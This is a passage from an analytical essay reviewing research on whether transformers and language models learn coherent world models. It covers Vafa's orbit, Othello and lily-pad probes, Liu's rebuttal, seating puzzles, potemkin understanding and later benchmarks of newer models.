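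The probe may be less revealing than it looks. Over a short step, the next position is roughly twice the present one minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force, whether or not it has learned a law that would be useful elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also kept the star's mass fixed and left the planet's out, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They didn't run Vafa's test, which is to fine-tune the network on new tasks, and only speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

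The reply shows that transformers can represent the force of gravity, which Vafa hadn't denied. "We're not asking are they capable," he told MIT, only whether they have "done it so far". The new results support his main point, since the networks with a long context predicted orbits better than those with a short one but encoded the force less well. Liu and colleagues agree that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *From Kepler to Newton*, goes further and says that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases, but experiments on one kind of orbit are not enough to support that claim.

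In his blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu objects to Vafa's standard itself. He argues that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and that several world models may fit the same facts equally well. On this view, the transformer does have a world model, Kepler's. This is a fair criticism of any test that accepts only one right answer. But the evidence for Kepler's model comes from the networks Liu's team trained. The network Vafa's team released had a badly distorted map, a complication Liu admits he "swept" under the rug. Vafa's training data contained only ellipses, so nothing in the data favoured Newton over Kepler. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails.

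*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different worry, arguing that fine-tuning is an "invasive adaptation" that corrupts the learned physics it is supposed to reveal. Fine-tuning may do some damage, but Liu probed the released network without changing it and still found a distorted map, so the damage can't be the whole explanation.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the frog example, with two to five lily pads, and to Othello. They compared transformers, which can look back at every token, with recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), both of which carry a running summary of the past.

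The networks had good inductive biases with two or three pads. These got worse with more pads, although every network's top prediction was still always legal with five. The transformer was consistently the worst. With five pads, it scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM. Five positions in a row make a very simple world, so this failure is arguably more surprising than the one on gravity.

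In Othello, more than 99% of each network's top predictions were legal moves. The table compares networks before and after next-token training. The last column shows their accuracy in predicting which colour had more discs, after fine-tuning on that question.

| Network | R-IB, before → after | D-IB, before → after | Majority colour, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
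| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Next-token training lowered the transformer's D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624 and left its R-IB almost unchanged, so by this measure learning to play legal Othello made the transformer worse. D-IB also fell for the other networks, but their R-IB rose. The untrained RNN, with an R-IB of 0.23 and a D-IB of 0.99, behaved much like the coin-tosser, so its later fall in D-IB is hardly a loss.

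The results in the last column don't fit the pessimistic reading. The answer there depends entirely on the board, and next-token training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. Every network's accuracy also improved on two other questions about the board. Next-token training evidently gave these networks something that helps with new tasks like these, although Vafa and colleagues write that they "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks". The two tests also differ in scope, because the researchers limited the probe to different orders of the same ten opening moves so that a network couldn't score well just by noticing which moves had been played.

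The published figures don't support their claim that networks with better probe scores did better on the three questions, which would be the practical reason to use the probe. They combine the two probe scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report only the absolute value of its correlation with accuracy. Recalculating from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same absolute values, about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but all three correlations are negative. The untrained RNN accounts for most of the negative correlation, because random guessing gives it by far the best ratio, but the correlations are still negative among the five trained networks alone. So these results give no reason to expect that a network with a better ratio will adapt better to new tasks.

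### Enough of the board to play on

If the networks don't sort Othello games by board, they may sort them by something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suspected they sort by the set of legal next moves, since next-token training rewards predicting those moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, just as the middle three lily pads in a row of five all do.

To check, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and for pairs whose legal moves differed. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. All five kinds of network showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the lily pads. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to draw the board. Even when the drawn board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the next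 move. The networks don't treat boards with the same legal moves as completely identical, or the first score would be close to zero. Probes like Nanda's can recover nearly the whole board from a similar network, so these networks may contain some of the missing information but not use it when they adapt.

Vafa connects these findings to the idea that networks rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that each work in some situations. In 2024, the pseudonymous researcher jylin04, Adam Karvonen and two others described Othello-GPT this way on the AI Alignment Forum. In his Wall Street Journal article *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’*, Mims gives the example of models that multiply numbers from 200 to 210 using different rules than they use for other numbers. Vafa told him that the idea "unlocked something for me" and that "this is exactly the thing that we're trying to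 describe".

"Bag of heuristics" describes some of his results better than others. Mims reports Vafa saying that the taxi network had learned separate rules from every possible starting point. But the map printed with the article comes from the random-walk network, and Beckmann and colleagues later found that this network encodes the taxi's position consistently, whatever the route. The orbit network's five formulas are also weak evidence for separate rules, for the reason given above. A network that consistently merged boards with the same legal moves would have a coherent world model with too few states, not a bag of heuristics. The transformer's R-IB of 0.70 in Othello is better evidence for a bag of heuristics. Merging boards can't lower that score, because it compares only games that have reached the same board, and the network still sometimes treated those games differently.

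## Whether the argument holds for large language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small networks trained from scratch on one kind of data. The orbit transformer has 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about a ten-thousandth as many as the largest language models by The Algorithmic Bridge's estimate. That publication's writer says a model of that size might fail where one with a trillion parameters succeeds, but still accepts Vafa's conclusion. No critic seems to have developed this objection at length.

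Large language models differ from a network trained on taxi routes in more than size. The network has only turns to learn from, whereas a language model is also trained on street guides and physics textbooks. The language models Vafa has tested are also old for the field, the newest dating from the first half of 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or advanced 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In December, Anthropic published a proof by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. A taxi network's failures may be weak evidence about systems that can produce such results.

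### One task or many

Some theory supports the objection. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* treats the hidden facts of a world as bits, each +1 or −1, which together determine the data a network sees. Any function of these bits can be written as a sum of products of those bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Reading one bit has degree 1, while checking whether three bits include an even number of −1s has degree 3. The researchers assume that a network settles on the solution with the lowest total degree.

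A network can compute an answer straight from the data, or it can recover the hidden bits first and work from those. On a single task the direct solution never has the higher degree, so the network has no reason to recover the world. With many tasks, the recovered bits can help with all of them, and recovering them pays off once

Σ deg(hᵢ | Φ) > d²

Here hᵢ is a task, Φ is the step that recovers the bits, and deg(hᵢ | Φ) is how much that step lowers the degree of the remaining work. If the mix of tasks also leans towards simple ones, then as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the lowest-degree solution recovers the true bits exactly, except perhaps for their order and signs.

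The researchers point out that next-token prediction can count as solving a large number of tasks. That seems truer of text, which covers a wide range of subjects, than of taxi routes. But the theorem requires an unlimited number of tasks and a network that always finds the simplest solution, and the outcome also depends on the network's architecture. In the researchers' own small experiments with flying and colliding objects, a standard transformer had almost no error on its training data but did worse than a modified one at speeds and sizes outside that data.

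The theory also supports Vafa's worry about fragility. For some tasks that depend heavily on the hidden bits, a direct solution that is perfect in training has a mean squared error above 1 in new situations, while a solution that goes through the recovered bits makes no errors. The right answers are all +1 or −1, so answering 0 every time would give an error of exactly 1 and do better than the direct solution.

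### Seating puzzles

The most direct test of whether language models keep track of a state is in the 2024 paper. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. Each clue may rule out some of the six possible arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. For the compression test, the researchers found two lists of clues that leave the same arrangements, then asked the model after each list whether a further statement was possible. They tried five statements per pair, and the model failed if it gave different answers after the two lists for any statement. For distinction recall, they used statements that are possible after one list but not after another.

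| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

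GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the whole arrangement, yet it failed the compression test for 79% of states. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on compression, and in an appendix that none exceeded 0.35, but Qwen's 0.53 is in their own table.)

The compression score is harsh because a pair fails if the verdicts conflict on even one of five statements. If the conflicts were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on about 27% of statements, which is still poor for a puzzle with six arrangements. The models could also reason step by step before answering, so some conflicts may be reasoning errors rather than failures to track the state.

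The table only partly supports the scale objection. The larger Llama-3 model did much better than the smaller one on distinction but only slightly better on compression. GPT-4 had three times the recall of GPT-3.5 but a lower compression score. The lower score may not mean GPT-4 is worse, since even the Connect-4 guesser does well on compression.

### Forces without a name

In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tried a version of the orbit experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force on it at ten of them. They told each model that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the extra numbers were forces. The model then had to fill in the missing numbers.

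Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The formulas it returned were simpler than those for the orbit transformer, though Vafa and colleagues caution that this may reflect the smaller experiment. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the language models predicted the trajectories accurately, but the prompt had included those trajectories.

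This test is fairer in one way than the one on the orbit transformer, because the model can get the scale of the forces from the labelled points without knowing the masses. In the published sample prompt, multiplying the force by the squared distance gives about 0.0212 at both of the labelled points shown. Anyone who thought of gravity could have calculated the other forces from that number. But the model had to calculate and write out 450 values in one answer, so a model that recognised the law might still have failed by making arithmetic errors or taking shortcuts. The experiment also covered only five solar systems, and the researchers call it small-scale.

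### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested concepts instead of states and turned Vafa's point about exams into a definition. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a small set of examples can rule out every misunderstanding. The researchers call the smallest such set a keystone. Any person who correctly sorts the examples in the keystone into valid and invalid ones will also sort every other possible example correctly.

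A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. Each wrong answer is called a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't rhyme.

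The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The average "potemkin rates" on these tasks were 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

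*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, so this criticism doesn't affect the 40% figures. The post's better criticisms are that the study has no human baseline and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues argue in the paper that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes in their examples. This is plausible for the rhyme but hard to judge for game theory without testing anyone.

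They also tried stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only modest gains. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would pass about 35% of the time.

In another experiment, which doesn't rely on a comparison with humans, the researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 31%. The figure was about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering. This is the best evidence in the paper that newer training methods reduce incoherence. However, when models wrote, answered and graded their own follow-up questions, about 33% of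 o3-mini's grades were wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on models released in 2026. The closest thing to the force test is *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which models design experiments to work out the laws of simulated worlds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half of the worlds, a large improvement on their predecessors. GPT-5.5 fitted the trajectories best but usually did not give the best explanations. It failed mostly because it didn't consider the right kind of law. This is the same gap as the one between Kepler's predictions and Newton's explanation, in a much stronger model, although a single language model graded the explanations.

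Pavel Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro a problem closer to Kepler's own. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun and a Mars-like planet from an Earth-like one, removed the labels and told the model that the data came from a "nanocircuit". He reports in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* that the model worked for 67 minutes and at one point tried a combination of two circles, which amounts to planets circling the sun, but never reached elliptical orbits. He ran the test once and concedes that hiding the spherical geometry may have made the task too hard. Kepler also knew he was looking at planets, so the trial is better evidence about discovery from scratch than about whether a model uses what it knows consistently.

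Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, definitions from an industry standard and subtly falsified versions of them. The models rejected the false definitions much more reliably than they accepted the true ones. This looks more like a tendency to reject definitions than an understanding of the terms. But the prompt printed in the paper has a place for the definition and not for the term it defines. If the models never saw the term, rejecting a terse definition would often be reasonable.

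Two other studies are relevant to consistency. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning when researchers made small changes to familiar logic puzzles. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), models simulated an environment while researchers repeated the same action with the same settings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave identical results 93% of the time, GPT-5 about 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro about 85%. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a changed phrase. A compression test would be harder because the histories would differ.

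### What a hard proof shows

Success in mathematics is better evidence of coherence than a high exam score. Each step of a proof has to be consistent with the earlier ones, and one contradiction can invalidate the proof. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of Anthropic's invariant subspace proof, so it can't be fluent nonsense. The Algorithmic Bridge's 2025 headline that AI models "are not ready to make scientific discoveries" is now wrong, at least for mathematics.

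Still, a proof is one successful sequence of steps, while Vafa's tests measure whether a model treats every pair of equivalent histories alike. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to work on and made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate is no sign of incoherence, because the problems are so hard. But published proofs can't show whether the model would reach the same conclusion on a problem stated in two different ways.

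Mathematical proofs also include much of the information a model needs to keep track of. A model can reread a definition or an earlier lemma, whereas a list of a taxi's turns doesn't include the intersection the taxi has reached. The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't reason consistently, but Vafa hasn't made that claim. They are weaker evidence of how well a model does when it has to work out the situation for itself.

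### Using flawed models and improving them

Vafa mostly advises caution. Researchers already apply language-model methods to proteins, genes and chemistry. If they only need accurate predictions on familiar cases, an incoherent world model may do little harm. According to the 2024 paper, it becomes a problem when they hope to learn something new about the world from the model itself.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with 95% accuracy on one sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same distribution. But it doesn't follow that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

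In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people judge what else a model can answer after seeing it answer one question. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because their abilities don't follow the pattern people expect. Someone who knows where a model fails can therefore find it useful despite its flawed world model, but a better model can be more dangerous when its users don't know its weaknesses. In the lecture summarised in *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, Vafa suggests accepting that world models are imperfect and evaluating models by how people use them.

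He sets a higher bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. He told the Harvard Gazette that it is "hard to imagine any notion of AGI" without a good world model. This does not rule out language models having one someday.

In the lecture, Vafa also lists ways to improve world models. One is to change the architecture, since state-space models such as Mamba seem to have better inductive biases than transformers. The evidence for this is limited, because state-space models did better on the lily pads but had mixed results on Othello.

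Another option is to move beyond next-token prediction, which Vafa thinks encourages unwanted heuristics. He mentions human feedback and methods that look for causes in data. *From Word to World* (2025) reports some encouraging results. With enough data, language models trained to predict the next state of text-based environments kept track of the state over long interactions. Their robustness depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered, which fits the taxi experiments, where models trained on random walks did better.

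Vafa's last suggestion is to combine neural networks with formal reasoning, in systems known as neuro-symbolic models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and three other language models write out a world's states, actions and transitions explicitly. A program can then run the result and check it for contradictions, which nobody can do with a map stored in a network's weights. The researchers also compare each generated world with a reference version, but only up to three transitions from the start. This comparison would miss errors that appear further along, as tests of the taxi network did when they used single-turn continuations.
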